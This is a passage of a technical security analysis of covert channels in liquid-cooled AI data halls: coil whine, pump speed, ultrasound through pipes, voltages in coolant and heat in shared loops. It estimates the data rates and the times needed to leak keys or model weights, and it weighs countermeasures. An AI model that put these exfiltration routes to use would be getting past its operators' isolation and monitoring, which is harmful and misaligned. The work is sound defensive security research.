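| −20 dB | 0 dB | 14.4 bit/s | 1,000 bit/s | 70 times |
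| 0 dB | 20 dB | 1,000 bit/s | 6,660 bit/s | 6.7 times |
| 20 dB | 40 dB | 6,660 bit/s | 13,290 bit/s | 2 times |

A quieter room helps faint signals the most, as with the 10 dB change worked out earlier. Guri's rates were far below these limits even when the signal was strong.

Lower noise also extends the range. In open space, sound spreads over a sphere and loses 20 dB each time the distance grows tenfold, so 20 dB less noise allows ten times the range. *SmartAttack* uses a more general model in which the received power falls as d^(−β), where d is the distance and β depends on the surroundings. In this model, 20 dB less noise multiplies the range by 100^(1/β), which is 10 for β = 2 and 4.6 for β = 3.

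Over longer distances, air absorbs more of a high-pitched sound, roughly 0.15 dB per metre at 10 kHz and 0.5 dB per metre at 20 kHz in ordinary indoor conditions. With 20 dB less noise, a signal that used to reach 6 m would reach 60 m if the air absorbed nothing. With absorption, it would reach about 36 m at 10 kHz and 23 m at 20 kHz.

Data halls are not open spaces, though. They have hard floors and metal cabinets, and IBM names reflective surfaces among the factors that determine a room's noise level. Close to a source, the direct sound dominates and fades with distance. Farther away, the echoes dominate, and their level is roughly the same throughout the room. For a source that radiates equally in all directions, the changeover is at about

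r = 0.057 √(V / T)

where r is in metres, V is the volume of the room in cubic metres and T is the time in seconds that a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. In a hall of 5,000 cubic metres with a T of one second, r is about 4 m. A signal that a phone could previously detect only within 2 m might then, with 20 dB less noise, be detectable almost anywhere in the hall. A much weaker signal would still fade into the noise near its rack. Rows of cabinets block and absorb some of the sound, so a real hall would fall between this case and open space.

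Echoes can also limit the data rate. At 50 bit/s, each bit lasts 20 milliseconds, but its echoes last much longer and overlap the bits that follow. The attacker may have to send more slowly or use a more complex receiver. An echoing hall could therefore extend the range of a slow channel without making it faster.

### Measured noise levels

NVIDIA puts the noise in traditional data centres at 85 dB or more, some of it from cooling fans. The Green Grid's *Silencing Your Noisy Data Center Infrastructure*, a 2019 article promoting liquid cooling, reports readings of 75 to 95 dBA in one data centre. The dBA scale gives more weight to the frequencies that people hear best. Kosch (2022), who worked for a company that sells immersion cooling, writes in *Sounds of the Data Center* that the noise sometimes exceeds 80 dBA. The figures are broadly consistent, but none comes with details of how it was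 measured.

Noise levels are better documented for individual machines. Lenovo's *Acoustical noise emissions* gives levels for one server, measured to an international standard. A typical version produces 46 dBA in operation, while a version with many GPUs produces 68 dBA, or 17 dB less when idle. These differences show how much noise air-cooled accelerators can add, but not how loud a room full of servers would be.

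For an attacker, the fans' share of the noise matters more than the total. Removing the fans lowers the noise in a frequency band by 20 dB if they produced 99% of its power, but by only 3 dB if they produced half. The Green Grid article attributes the highest noise levels to air-conditioning equipment, and Islam and colleagues also found that the air conditioner drowned out the servers in a university data centre. A hall built for fully liquid-cooled racks can also use less air conditioning, so noise from both the fans and the air conditioning would fall.

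Measurements from such a hall are hard to find. NVIDIA says its fully liquid-cooled servers make less noise, and Kosch calls immersion cooling quiet, but neither gives a noise level.

Liquid cooling does not always make a room quiet. Heydari, Soud and colleagues (2024), in *Liquid-to-Air Coolant Distribution Units Performance and Considerations for Server Rooms Upgrade*, tested a coolant distribution unit whose fans release up to 24 kW of heat into the room. At a 6 kW load, the fans averaged less than 40% of their maximum setting and the noise was 63 dB. At full fan speed the noise was 96 dB, higher than the figures for most air-cooled halls. In the tests at 24 kW and above, the fans ran at or near full speed almost the whole time. Heydari and colleagues recommend staying below 85% of the unit's cooling capacity, partly because of the noise.

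The paper does not give the microphone's distance, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for whole rooms. But they suggest that a hall with such units, or sidecars, could remain as loud as before. A CDU that passes its heat to building water does not need these large fans, but its pumps still make noise, and the pump tones might carry data.

### Why loudness is a poor guide

None of these sources breaks the noise down by frequency, and a total in dBA is a poor measure of the noise between 8 and 20 kHz. If that band contains a thousandth of the total sound power, doubling the sound power in it raises the total by only 0.004 dB. A hall could become 20 dB quieter overall with hardly any change in the band where the sound from Guri's server was strongest, and the noise in that band could also change a lot with little effect on the total.

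Genkin, Shamir and Tromer argue that fan noise seldom masks the sound of electronics. They found useful signals mostly above 10 kHz, whereas typical fan and room noise is concentrated at lower frequencies and can be filtered out. If data halls were the same, quiet racks would make little difference to an attacker who uses the higher frequencies. However, a microphone in a laptop fan's exhaust air picked up strong noise over a wide range of frequencies, and the fan's motor caused electrical interference, so the researchers paused the attack until the fan switched off. An attacker could not do this with a working air-cooled AI server, because its fans do not stop.

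Server fans are also smaller and faster than most desktop fans. A seven-blade fan spinning at 15,000 rpm has its main tone at 1,750 Hz and its sixth harmonic at 10.5 kHz, which is inside the band of Guri's server. Turbulence adds noise between the tones. Server fans therefore plausibly hide more coil whine than laptop fans do, but only a measurement by frequency band could show how much.

### Sound from AI accelerators

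Accelerators draw far more power than the processors in these experiments, and the amount they draw changes quickly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, as it trained and ran AI models. Most of the variation was at frequencies below 1 MHz. That range includes the whole audible band, so the current could plausibly cause coil whine, but the study did not record any sound.

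The closest acoustic study used a gaming card. In *Music to My Ears*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) placed a microphone with a parabolic reflector beside a desktop computer containing an NVIDIA RTX 2060 Super. They used a classifier to identify, from the sound, which of ten well-known image-recognition networks the card was running. With varied colour images as input, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time at 10 cm, 63.5% at 60 cm and 49% at 120 cm, compared with 10% for guessing. When the card ran modified designs that were absent from the training recordings, the classifier identified the original family at best about 42% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

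The test conditions favoured the listener because Arefin and Serwadda removed the computer's side panel and fixed the card's fan at 60% speed, so that changes in fan noise would not affect the result. They recorded the training and test sounds on different days, which reduces the risk that the classifier had learned the background noise. They suggest several sources for the sound, including coils, capacitors and thermal expansion, but the classification results do not show which of these produced it.

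The researchers recorded tones at 35, 58 and 70 kHz, well above most fan noise, but these frequencies are uncertain. The paper gives the clock rate of the analogue-to-digital converter as 187.5 kHz, and a converter of this type normally needs several clock cycles for each sample. If the true sampling rate was lower than the researchers assumed, the tones would appear at the wrong frequencies, although a classifier could still tell them apart.

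This was a side channel, and no one appears to have published a covert data rate for coil whine from an AI accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *Techie creates a database of coil-whining graphics cards* describes an open collection that also covers power supplies and liquid-cooler pumps. The collection could help identify noisy models, but it relies on reports from the public, so it can't replace controlled measurements.

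An AI rack also converts power differently from a desktop. Malware on one GPU controls only a small fraction of the load on the shared power shelves, and energy storage may smooth some of the changes in that load before they reach the shelves. The voltage regulators next to the GPU respond directly to its workload, so they are more likely to produce a useful signal.

### Sealed panels and noisy neighbours

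Liquid cooling helps an eavesdropper by removing fan noise, but hinders them by removing the ventilation openings that let sound out. Genkin and colleagues recorded a computer through a double metal honeycomb, a type of vent that blocks radio waves but lets air through, and the sound passed almost unhindered. When they covered the vent with cardboard, the signal disappeared.

The sealed front panels of NVIDIA's fanless trays should have a similar effect, although NVIDIA has not published acoustic tests of them. Sound leaks easily through small gaps. If gaps made up 1% of a panel's area, it could reduce the sound by no more than about 20 dB, however thick the metal. A 20 dB reduction would still cancel out the 20 dB drop in noise in the earlier example. The back of a tray has connections for coolant, power and data, and the metal frame can carry vibration past the panel.

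How easily the electronics can be heard therefore depends on the type of rack and the rest of the room. Hybrid-cooled racks keep both their fans and their openings, so their electronics are probably about as hard to hear as before. A fully liquid-cooled rack beside a loud sidecar may be the hardest to hear, because its panels are sealed and there is plenty of background noise. The same rack in a quiet hall could be easier or harder to hear than an air-cooled one, depending on whether the panels reduce the signal more than removing the fans reduces the noise.

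In a fully liquid-cooled tray, cold plates or similar metal parts must also cool the voltage regulators. Their weight and the soft pads that usually fill the gaps should damp some vibration, but the same contact could instead carry vibration into the metal and the coolant. There appear to be no published measurements of either effect.

Neighbouring electronics can hide a signal too. If 72 GPUs made equal noise in the same band and a microphone were equally far from all of them, one GPU would be about 18.5 dB quieter than the other 71 combined. By Shannon's formula, a band 1 kHz wide could still carry 20 bit/s, enough in theory to send a 256-bit key in 13 seconds. A microphone much closer to the chosen GPU would allow a higher rate. Malware that controlled all 72 GPUs could raise the signal's average power by about 18.6 dB over that of a single GPU. It would rarely gain more, because the wavelength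 of sound at 10 kHz is only 3.4 cm, so waves from different trays would arrive out of step.

Genkin and colleagues could distinguish computers of the same model by sound, and they note that a listener can also use direction to separate them. Running extra work on the same processor did not reliably hide the signal. In one test, it moved the useful signal from 35–38 kHz down to 32–35 kHz, where more sensitive microphones are available. These results came from small numbers of computers, mostly laptops, and picking out one machine would be much harder in a hall with thousands of GPUs.

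The position of the microphone may matter more than any of this. A phone in a technician's pocket is outside the sealed panels and has to pick out one rack among many. Removing the fans is most likely to help a microphone planted inside a tray, which would be centimetres from the voltage regulators with no panel in the way.

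## Can pumps, pipes and coolant carry a signal?

Pumps, pipes and coolant can carry a signal, but mostly for an attacker who has hidden a device in or on the plumbing. Researchers have sent 10,000 bits per second along a steel pipe and millions of bits per second through a few centimetres of metal, but they used ultrasonic transducers, which servers do not contain. The pumps are the only standard part of the loop that could transmit useful amounts of data, and malware would normally need access to the cooling controls to use them. None of the experiments took place on a data centre's coolant loop.

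### What sets the pump speed

A CDU's pumps usually respond to pressure or flow, not directly to heat. Mark Crawford's 2026 article for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers describes tests of a CDU that served eight 25 kW racks. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, read the unit's sensors and adjusted the pumps. One mode kept the pressure drop across the system constant, and another kept the flow constant. Temperature is usually controlled separately. A CDU that passes heat to building water typically adjusts a valve on the building side, while one that passes heat to air adjusts its fans.

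Heydari, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024), in *Parameters of performance*, tested a liquid-to-air CDU with three pumps, six fans and a rated capacity of 91 kW, using electric heaters in place of servers. When the team kept the flow fixed and raised the heat load from 10% to 100%, the pumps' power draw did not change. In another test, the CDU kept the pressure constant while the team disconnected heaters and their cooling loops one by one, reducing the load from about 52 to 8.5 kW. The pumps slowed at each step, but probably because of the disconnected loops rather than the lower heat load. With fewer loops connected, the pumps needed to move less coolant to maintain the same pressure.

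A server's workload alone should therefore have little effect on the pumps in either mode. Warm coolant flows more easily, so a hot rack might change the pump speed slightly. The workload would affect the pumps more if each rack had a valve that opened further as its coolant got hotter, or if the operator let the pumps follow temperature to save energy. Malware could then speed up the pumps by making the GPUs work harder. If a CDU served ten similar racks, one rack could change the total flow by at most about a tenth.

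Heat affected the CDU's fans, but not always in a way that an attacker could use. At 8.5 kW, with the coolant set to 35°C, the fan speed fluctuated even though the load was constant. Adjusting the controller made the speed steadier, but large swings returned in a later test with two heaters connected. With air at 27°C, the fans ran at full speed at half load and above. A sidecar's fans can therefore reveal changes in GPU work only when the load is high enough for steady control and low enough that the fans are not already at full speed.

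### Malware in the cooling controls

Commands to a CDU normally come from its own control panel, the building management system or the software that oversees the racks. A program on a GPU server should have no access to any of these. Malware might gain access by spreading to the management network, or an attacker might get in through the manufacturer's remote support connection.

Pressure changes travel through water at more than a kilometre per second, so a change at the pump would reach every rack on the loop almost at once. The machinery is much slower. Motorised valves commonly take tens of seconds to open or close, and pump controls usually change the pump's speed over several seconds to avoid pressure surges. *Balancing Thermal SLAs, Efficiency, and Resiliency in AI-Ready Colocation Data Centers*, Holba's article for the equipment maker Honeywell, contrasts AI workloads that change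 in milliseconds with cooling that works at "mechanical speed".

If each bit took ten seconds, a pump would need about 43 minutes to send a 256-bit key. Small changes in pump speed might settle faster, as they did with the desktop fans that Li and colleagues monitored with radar, but no one appears to have tested this on a CDU.

A pump's main tones rise and fall with its speed, so a vibration sensor held against a pipe, possibly outside the hall, could pick up a signal sent by changing that speed. The servers could also receive it through the temperature sensors in their chips. When Heydari and colleagues raised the flow from 55 to 80 litres per minute, the surface of the heaters cooled by 3.5°C. A further increase to 94 cooled it by only 0.9°C. A sensor that reads in steps of 1°C could register the larger change if the chip's workload stayed steady.

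This path matters most where the servers and the cooling equipment are on separate networks and only the cooling network has an outside connection. Malware on both networks could send messages to the servers by changing the coolant flow, and send messages out by varying the servers' heat output, which the CDU's temperature sensors would record. The outward direction would be slow because it depends on how quickly the coolant carries heat. Neither end would need planted hardware. BitWhisper works in a similar way between two desktop computers, but there appears to be no published test on a coolant loop.

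### Ultrasound through metal and water

The fastest rates for sound in MIRI's survey come from transducers that face each other across a few centimetres of material. The material was a steel wall in *A high-performance ultrasonic system for the simultaneous transmission of data and power* (Lawry and colleagues, 2013) and an aluminium plate in *Ultrasonic Through-Metal Communication Based on Deep-Learning-Assisted Echo Cancellation* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). It was a layer of liquid between two pieces of steel in *Estimating channel capacity and power transfer efficiency of a multi-layer acoustic-electric channel* (Chakraborty, Wilt and colleagues, 2013) and *Ultrasonic Energy and Data Transfer through a Metal—Liquid Multi-Layer Channel* (Pereira, Braga and Kubrusly, 2023).

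Tests along pipes come closer to the conditions in a coolant loop. Argonne National Laboratory's *Transmission of Information by Acoustic Communication along Metal Pathways in Nuclear Facilities* (2019) describes a test on a stainless steel pipe of a type used in nuclear plants. Chakraborty, Saulnier and colleagues tested a longer pipe in *Low-power, low-rate ultrasonic communications system transmitting axially along a cylindrical pipe* (2015). Fishta, Raviola and Fiori review tests on water pipes, including their own on a city water main, in *From Radio to In-Pipe Acoustic Communication for Smart Water Networks* (2023).

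| Experiment | Path | Distance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawry and colleagues | through steel | 6.4 cm | 17.37 Mbit/s |
| Zhang and colleagues | through aluminium | 5 cm | 2 Mbit/s |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, 2013 | across steel, water and steel | 11.5 cm | several Mbit/s (calculated) |
| Pereira and colleagues | across steel, coolant mixture and steel | 11 cm | 19.2 kbit/s |
| Argonne National Laboratory | along a steel pipe | 1.8 m | 10 kbit/s |
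| Chakraborty and colleagues, 2015 | along a pipe, in air and in water | 4.8 m | 100 bit/s |
| Fishta and colleagues | along a city water main | 73 m | 2.5 bit/s |

The 4 Mbit/s that MIRI gives for the steel-water-steel path is a calculated rate, though MIRI describes it as demonstrated. Chakraborty and colleagues measured how well the layers passed sound and then calculated how much data they could carry. Later papers present the calculation as an experimental result. Camerini, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanical Strain, Temperature, and Misalignment Effects on Data Communication*, write that the experiments "yielded a data transmission rate of 4 Mbps", and Pereira and colleagues give 4.4 Mbit/s. MIRI cites the figure through a review by Fishta and colleagues, but that review describes a test by Chakraborty's group along a pipe instead.

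Even the short paths needed careful preparation. In the aluminium plate, echoes lasted about 49 microseconds. At 2 Mbit/s a new bit starts every half microsecond, so each bit overlapped with the echoes of nearly a hundred earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues removed the echoes with a neural network trained on recordings from their own equipment. Noise at first made Pereira and colleagues' link unusable. A filter made it work with a 12% error rate, and automatic adjustment of the receiver reduced this to 5%.

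Camerini and colleagues found that transducers on opposite sides of a steel-water-steel barrier had to be aligned so that they overlapped by at least about 40%. Warm coolant would not be an obstacle, because heating from 30 to 100°C changed the signal by less than 1 dB.

Cutting off the electricity to a hidden transmitter might not stop it. Pereira and colleagues built one with no battery or power cable. It ran on 66 mW delivered as ultrasound through the plates and the liquid.

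### Sound along metres of pipe

Argonne National Laboratory wanted to send data into and out of a reactor's containment building, whose thick concrete walls with steel liners block ordinary wireless links. Pipes already pass through those walls, just as cooling pipes pass through the walls of a data hall. The team sent a 90 kB image along a pipe heated to as much as 150°C, with less than one error per thousand bits. They used waves that shake the metal sideways, because these do not pass into the water inside. A receiver has to touch the pipe to pick them up.

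The team also tested two straight pipes welded to a 90-degree elbow. The signal spread out in time, probably because the welds reflected and scattered it. After correcting the distortion in a series of ten short pulses, the team concluded that 100 kbit/s was "achievable, in principle", but it did not test this with real data. Sending the 560 billion bits of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1.8 years at 10 kbit/s and about 65 days at 100 kbit/s.

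The pipe that Chakraborty and colleagues used in 2015 could also carry more than the 100 bit/s they achieved, because they designed their system for low power and transmitted with only about 5 mW.

On the city water main, echoes limited the data rate more than noise did. Fishta and colleagues found that the signal was 28 dB above the loudest noise they had recorded. But the main formed a ring, so sound reached the receiver by routes of different lengths, and sound that arrived late interfered with later bits. The manifolds in a data hall have many more branches over much shorter distances, so they would produce more echoes, but the echoes would fade sooner.

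Buried pipes are also a poor guide to how far a signal could travel indoors. *A Wireless Communication System for Urban Water Supply Networks* (Fishta, Raviola and Fiori, 2022) notes that a flexible buried pipe loses sound to its wall and the surrounding soil. Their later review describes a test in which Farai and colleagues used a vibration motor on a polyethylene pipe and estimated a maximum range of 18 m exposed but only 5 m buried. *Wideband modeling of the acoustic water pipe channel* reports that sound at frequencies up to 50 kHz travels through a water pipe with very little loss. The length of the pipes in a data hall may therefore matter less than the fittings between them.

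### From a cold plate to the building's pipes

Sound from a cold plate would have to pass through connectors, manifolds and often hoses to reach the CDU. Flexible hoses can greatly reduce sound in fluid-filled pipes, according to *Acoustic transmission loss of a fluid-filled rubber hose*, a study of a 1.5 m water-filled hose.

Junctions weaken sound as well. If tray hoses with a 10 mm bore connect to a rigid manifold with a 40 mm bore, only about 6% of the sound power from one hose would continue in each direction along the manifold at frequencies below about 20 kHz. When that sound reached another tray's hose, about 6% of its power would enter the hose. A signal between trays would therefore lose about 25 dB at the two junctions, not counting connectors or bends. A strong transducer could overcome that loss, but a stock component that makes only a faint sound might not.

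Sound may pass through the CDU's heat exchanger into the building water. A flat steel plate half a millimetre thick, with water on both sides, reduces a 10 kHz sound by well under 1 dB. The narrow channels in a real heat exchanger would scatter some of the sound, but a signal could in principle still cross into pipes that lead outdoors. There appear to be no published measurements of how much would survive.

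Of the standard parts in a tray, voltage regulators are the most plausible transmitter, because malware can vary their coil whine and a cold plate may touch them. At an ideal flat boundary, sound passes from copper into water about 3,000 times as efficiently as into air, so a sensor in the coolant might pick up coil whine better than a microphone in the room. That advantage is only conjecture, because real cold plates vibrate in more complicated ways.

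Malware could act as the transmitter on such a path, but the attacker would probably have to plant the receiver. A CDU's own pressure sensors are meant to track changes in pumping, and their controls are unlikely to record thousands of vibrations per second. The pumps would also add noise, but it might hide little of the coil whine. Fishta and colleagues found that most noise in water mains was below 500 Hz, and coil whine is mostly at higher frequencies.

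### Electrical signals in the coolant

A voltage applied to the coolant at one point can produce a measurable voltage farther along. The resistance of the liquid between the two points is

R = L / (σA)

where L is the length of the column, A is its cross-section and σ is the liquid's electrical conductivity. MIRI considers a column 2 m long with a cross-section of 1 cm², filled with treated water of 10 microsiemens per centimetre (µS/cm). Its resistance is 20 million ohms (20 MΩ).

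Any resistance produces a small random voltage because of heat. Its size is √(4kTRB), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and B is the bandwidth. For a band 100 kHz wide, MIRI calculates about 200 microvolts. A 10 mV signal is 50 times larger, which gives an SNR of 2,500, or 34 dB. MIRI puts the resulting capacity at about 1.5 Mbit/s, but Shannon's formula gives

C = 100,000 × log₂(1 + 2,500) ≈ 1,130,000 bit/s

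or about 1.1 Mbit/s. The error does not affect MIRI's main claim, which is that a receiver could extract "hundreds of kbps or more".

The assumed bandwidth is a bigger problem, because stray capacitance between the liquid and nearby grounded metal weakens high frequencies. In a simple circuit, this begins at about 1/(2πRS), where R is the resistance and S is the stray capacitance. With a resistance of 20 MΩ, a bandwidth of 100 kHz requires a stray capacitance of no more than about 0.08 picofarads. Two metres of hose beside a metal frame would more plausibly have 20 picofarads or more, so the signal would start to weaken at around 400 Hz. A sensitive receiver could still use part of the signal above that frequency, but 1.1 Mbit/s is optimistic for this column.

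A more conductive coolant helps the attacker if nothing grounds the column. The water-glycol mixture in NVIDIA's racks normally needs anti-corrosion additives, which often contain salts that make it much more conductive than treated water. If its conductivity were 2,000 µS/cm, an illustrative value rather than a measurement, the resistance would be 200 times lower, at 100,000 ohms. The SNR in the same 100 kHz band would rise to 57 dB and the capacity to about 1.9 Mbit/s. With 20 picofarads of stray capacitance, the signal would start to weaken at about 80 kHz, close to the bandwidth that MIRI assumed.

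In a real rack, however, the coolant touches metal cold plates, connectors and manifolds, which are normally connected to the grounded frame. Inside a grounded metal pipe of radius a, a voltage in the liquid falls with distance x roughly as

V ∝ e^(−2.4x/a)

The signal loses about 42 dB for each pipe diameter it travels, whatever the liquid's conductivity. In a pipe with a 10 mm bore, a 10 mV signal would fall below a trillionth of a volt after 5 cm, which is far too small to detect. Grounding works less well at very low frequencies because a thin layer at the metal's surface resists slow changes in current. Even so, a 1 Hz signal in the glycol mixture would probably fade within tens of centimetres.

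MIRI's estimate is therefore most relevant to a length of insulating hose with hidden electrodes at both ends. A signal crossing a grounded manifold would lose nearly all its strength. A metal pipe, though, conducts electricity millions of times better than the coolant inside it. Electrical noise that reaches a rack's frame could travel along the pipe, or along other metal connected to the frame, as a conducted emission.

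### Which paths need planted hardware

The table assumes that the attacker uses stock parts wherever they could plausibly work.

| Path | Transmitter | Receiver | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump speed, through the cooling controls | Malware in the controls | Chip temperature sensors, or a vibration sensor on a pipe | Inferred from CDU tests |
| Pump speed, through workload | Malware on servers | Malware in the cooling controls, or a vibration sensor on a pipe | Possible only in some control modes |
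| Ultrasound in pipes or coolant | Planted | Planted | Tested on other pipes |
| Coil whine in coolant | Malware on servers | Planted | Conjecture |
| Voltage in coolant | Planted | Planted | Calculated |

An attacker with no planted hardware can therefore use only slow signals, through the pumps or through heat, and needs malware in the cooling controls or access to their records. These signals are fast enough to steal a key but not the weights of a large model. An owner who can hide transducers in the plumbing can send data much faster. Argonne National Laboratory sent 10 kbit/s along a pipe, which is already more than the few kilobits per second that MIRI would tolerate.

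MIRI proposes blocking sound in the coolant by letting the water fall through open air inside a tank. The tank could be transparent so that inspectors can spot hidden cables. To block electrical signals, MIRI would ground both the metal pipes and the water to the enclosure around the racks.

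## How much information can heat carry through a coolant loop?

Malware that controlled every GPU in a rack could probably send tens of bits per hour through a shared coolant loop, enough to leak an encryption key overnight. Malware on a single GPU could send almost nothing, because the coolant mixes that GPU's heat with heat from hundreds of others. These estimates are based on physics and records from liquid-cooled machines in normal use, not on tests of such a channel.

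### From adjacent desktops to adjacent cores

In *BitWhisper*, Guri and colleagues (2015) placed two ordinary desktop computers side by side in an office. One ran heavy calculations to heat the other, the receiver, whose sensors reported in steps of 1°C. The computers exchanged 1 to 8 bits per hour at distances of up to 40 cm. With the cases next to each other, the receiver took three minutes to register the first degree and 26 minutes to warm by four degrees. At 30 to 35 cm, it warmed by one degree at most.

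The layout mattered as much as the distance. When the transmitter's back pointed at the receiver's side from 6 cm away, the receiver warmed by the first degree in less than two minutes. When the computers stood side by side on a table in the middle of a room, this took about 25 minutes, because no wall or furniture kept the warm air near them. The transmitting program also worked from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others, but it warmed the receiver by 3°C instead of 4°C.

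A larger heat source reaches farther. In *HVACKer*, Mirsky, Guri and Elovici (2017) used an office air conditioner to send 40 bits per hour to a desktop 3 m away. In their scenario, the attacker takes over the building's cooling system through the internet and uses it to send commands to malware on isolated computers. Sending a new 128-bit encryption key, plus a few control bits, took about three and a half hours.

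Heat carries data much faster inside a chip, where it travels only millimetres. Masti, Rai and colleagues (2015), in *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms*, ran two programs on an eight-core server processor and let each read the temperature of its own core. Programs on neighbouring cores communicated at up to 0.33 bit/s. Programs that took turns on the same core reached 12.5 bit/s, more than 5,000 times the best rate between desktops. Two cores away, the signal had more errors than between neighbouring cores, even with twice as long for each bit, and three cores away the team could not decode it at that speed.

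Both published rates look too low for the error correction that Masti and colleagues chose. Their code adds three check bits to every four data bits, which leaves four sevenths of the raw rate for data, or about 0.76 and 29 bit/s. The published rates are a quarter of the raw rate. However, the code can correct only one error in each seven-bit block, so some errors would remain.

Chips can also leak information through heat without malware on the transmitting side. *Thermal-Aware 3D Design for Side-Channel Information Leakage* (2025) covers attackers who read a chip's built-in sensors and attackers who remove its packaging to attach their own sensors. It notes that infrared cameras can also record a chip's temperature. A cold plate would block the camera's view, but it would not stop a program from reading the built-in sensors.

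### Why thermal channels are slow

Two properties determine how quickly an object's temperature can change. Its heat capacity, C, is the energy needed to warm it by one degree. Its thermal resistance, R, is the temperature difference needed to drive one watt of heat out of it. Their product is the time constant:

τ = R × C

If the heating power rises suddenly by P watts, the temperature rises by

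ΔT = P × R × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

after t seconds. The rise reaches 63% of its final value after one time constant and 95% after three. If the power instead rises and falls steadily f times per second, the temperature swing is smaller than it would be for a very slow change, by a factor of

1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

The object therefore acts as a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. The weakening becomes strong at a frequency of about 1/(2πτ). Well above that, doubling the signal's frequency halves the temperature swing.

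Real equipment has several time constants. In one test by Masti and colleagues, a core warmed by 5°C in the first 25 milliseconds of heavy work and then slowly by another 3°C. When the work stopped, most of the increase disappeared just as quickly, but the last 3°C took 11 seconds. The fast change probably comes from the silicon near the sensor and the slow change from the rest of the chip and its heat sink. A desktop case and the air around it take minutes to warm.

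A liquid-cooled rack responds faster than a desktop case because flowing coolant has a very low thermal resistance. At the 130 litres per minute that QCT gives for a GB200 rack, the coolant carries away roughly 8.6 kW for each degree it warms. For the heat capacity, Sunkara (2026), in *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers*, assumes 12,000 joules per degree for eight GPUs with their cold plates, other metal parts and water. Nine such groups make 72 GPUs and 108,000 joules per degree. The time constant is then

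τ = 108,000 / 8,600 ≈ 12.6 seconds

If each bit lasted three time constants, a rack could send about 95 bits per hour. Shorter bits are possible but produce a weaker signal. A five-second burst of heat would produce only about a third of the full temperature rise. Long pipes, heat exchangers and tanks add further delays.

### How much one rack warms the coolant

A GB300 rack transfers 118 kW to its coolant. If the flow rate is the same as for a GB200 rack, the coolant warms by about 14°C. When one GPU raises its power by 1 kW, the coolant leaving the rack is only about 0.12°C warmer. If a CDU serves ten such racks, their return flows mix, and the change shrinks to about 0.012°C.

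| Change in power | Coolant leaving the rack | Mixed coolant from ten racks |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, 1 kW | 0.12°C | 0.012°C |
| One compute tray of four GPUs, 4 kW | 0.47°C | 0.047°C |
| All 72 GPUs, 72 kW | 8.4°C | 0.84°C |

These are final values, which the coolant reaches only if the change lasts for several time constants.

A single reading from a computer's own sensors, with steps of 1°C, would miss most of the changes in the table. Industrial sensors for liquids are often finer, with steps of perhaps 0.1°C. An attacker can also average many readings. Mirsky and colleagues averaged about 200 readings, taken over a minute, to follow changes smaller than one step of their sensor. Averaging works only if noise moves the readings back and forth between steps.

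Averaging takes time, though. A sensor with steps of 0.1°C has a typical rounding error of about 0.03°C. To detect a change of 0.012°C reliably, an attacker would need to average about 50 readings. At one reading every 15 seconds, each bit would take more than 12 minutes, even if every other machine on the loop kept its power constant.

### Normal load swings

Power draw varies on other machines. Shin, Oles and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer*, analysed a year of records from Summit, which had 27,756 water-cooled GPUs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that operated Summit, reports that the machine's power could swing by up to 7 MW in less than a minute. After a jump in power, the returning water grew warmer, and the cooling plant responded about a minute later. After a drop, the water took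 much longer to return to its earlier temperature.

These swings from normal work would interfere with an attacker's thermal signal because they fall in the same frequency range the signal has to use. Shin and colleagues found that the largest swings most often repeated about every 200 seconds. A rack with a time constant of 12.6 seconds would pass a swing that slow at 93% of its full size. But about 97% of the jobs on Summit had no large jumps in power, so malware could wait for a quiet period.

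According to the measurements that Sunkara uses, the power draw of a GPU in steady AI training typically varies by less than 18% around its average. When the job saves its progress, the power jumps by 25 to 35% for 5 to 15 seconds. When a GPU answers users' requests, its power varies by about 24% and changes more often. These figures come from the A100, an older GPU that peaked at about 400 W in these tests.

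Shannon's formula gives a rough estimate of the channel's capacity. Suppose ten racks share a CDU, one of them runs the malware, and the power of each of the other nine varies by about 10 kW around its average. If those nine vary independently, their combined variation is about 30 kW. Malware that switches a 72 kW load on and off moves the total 36 kW above and below its average. With the rack's filter frequency of about 0.013 Hz as the bandwidth, the capacity is about 59 bits per hour, so a 256-bit key would take a little over four hours to send.

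If the nine racks work on the same training job, their power rises and falls together, and the combined variation grows to 90 kW. This reduces the capacity to about 10 bits per hour, and sending the key would take 26 hours. Malware that controls only one GPU and 1 kW could send just 0.02 bits per hour even in the 30 kW case, so the key would take about 1.6 years. These figures are rough estimates, not strict limits, because a precise sensor with frequent readings could follow somewhat faster changes.

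### Coolant compared with room air

Coolant carries heat farther and faster than room air does. At 130 litres per minute, it flows through a 40 mm bore pipe at about 1.7 metres per second, so warm coolant could travel 50 m in half a minute. The pipe also confines the heat, whereas the warm air in *BitWhisper* spread out and became undetectable within half a metre.

Some cooling systems increase the flow to a rack when its coolant gets too warm, which brings the temperature back down and erases an attacker's slow signals from it. Sunkara estimates that the sensor, the calculation and the valve together take 30 to 50 seconds to respond. Faster changes would still appear in the coolant temperature. Slower ones would appear in the flow rate or the valve position, so someone who could read those records might still recover the message.

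The CDU normally supplies coolant to the racks at a steady temperature, so most of a rack's signal should disappear before the coolant reaches neighbouring racks. The signal is strongest in the pipe between the transmitting rack and the CDU, where the sensors that monitor the rack's cooling are likely to be.

### Who could read the signal

The most realistic receiver is a person or program with access to the cooling records. Summit's plant recorded its mechanical and electrical data about every 15 seconds, fast enough to follow the thermal signals estimated above. The plant sent this data over BACnet, a common network standard for building equipment. In *HVACKer*, Mirsky and colleagues warned that operators sometimes connect such networks to the internet. They found 36,287 internet-facing portals for one brand of building-control system in 2015, and only 269 used encrypted web connections.

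Outside companies may also have access to cooling data. OLCF (2019) describes working with a technology company, Providentia Worldwide, to build a monitoring system for Summit's cooling plant. Nothing suggests that the company misused its access, but the arrangement shows that more people can have access to cooling data than to the data on the servers.

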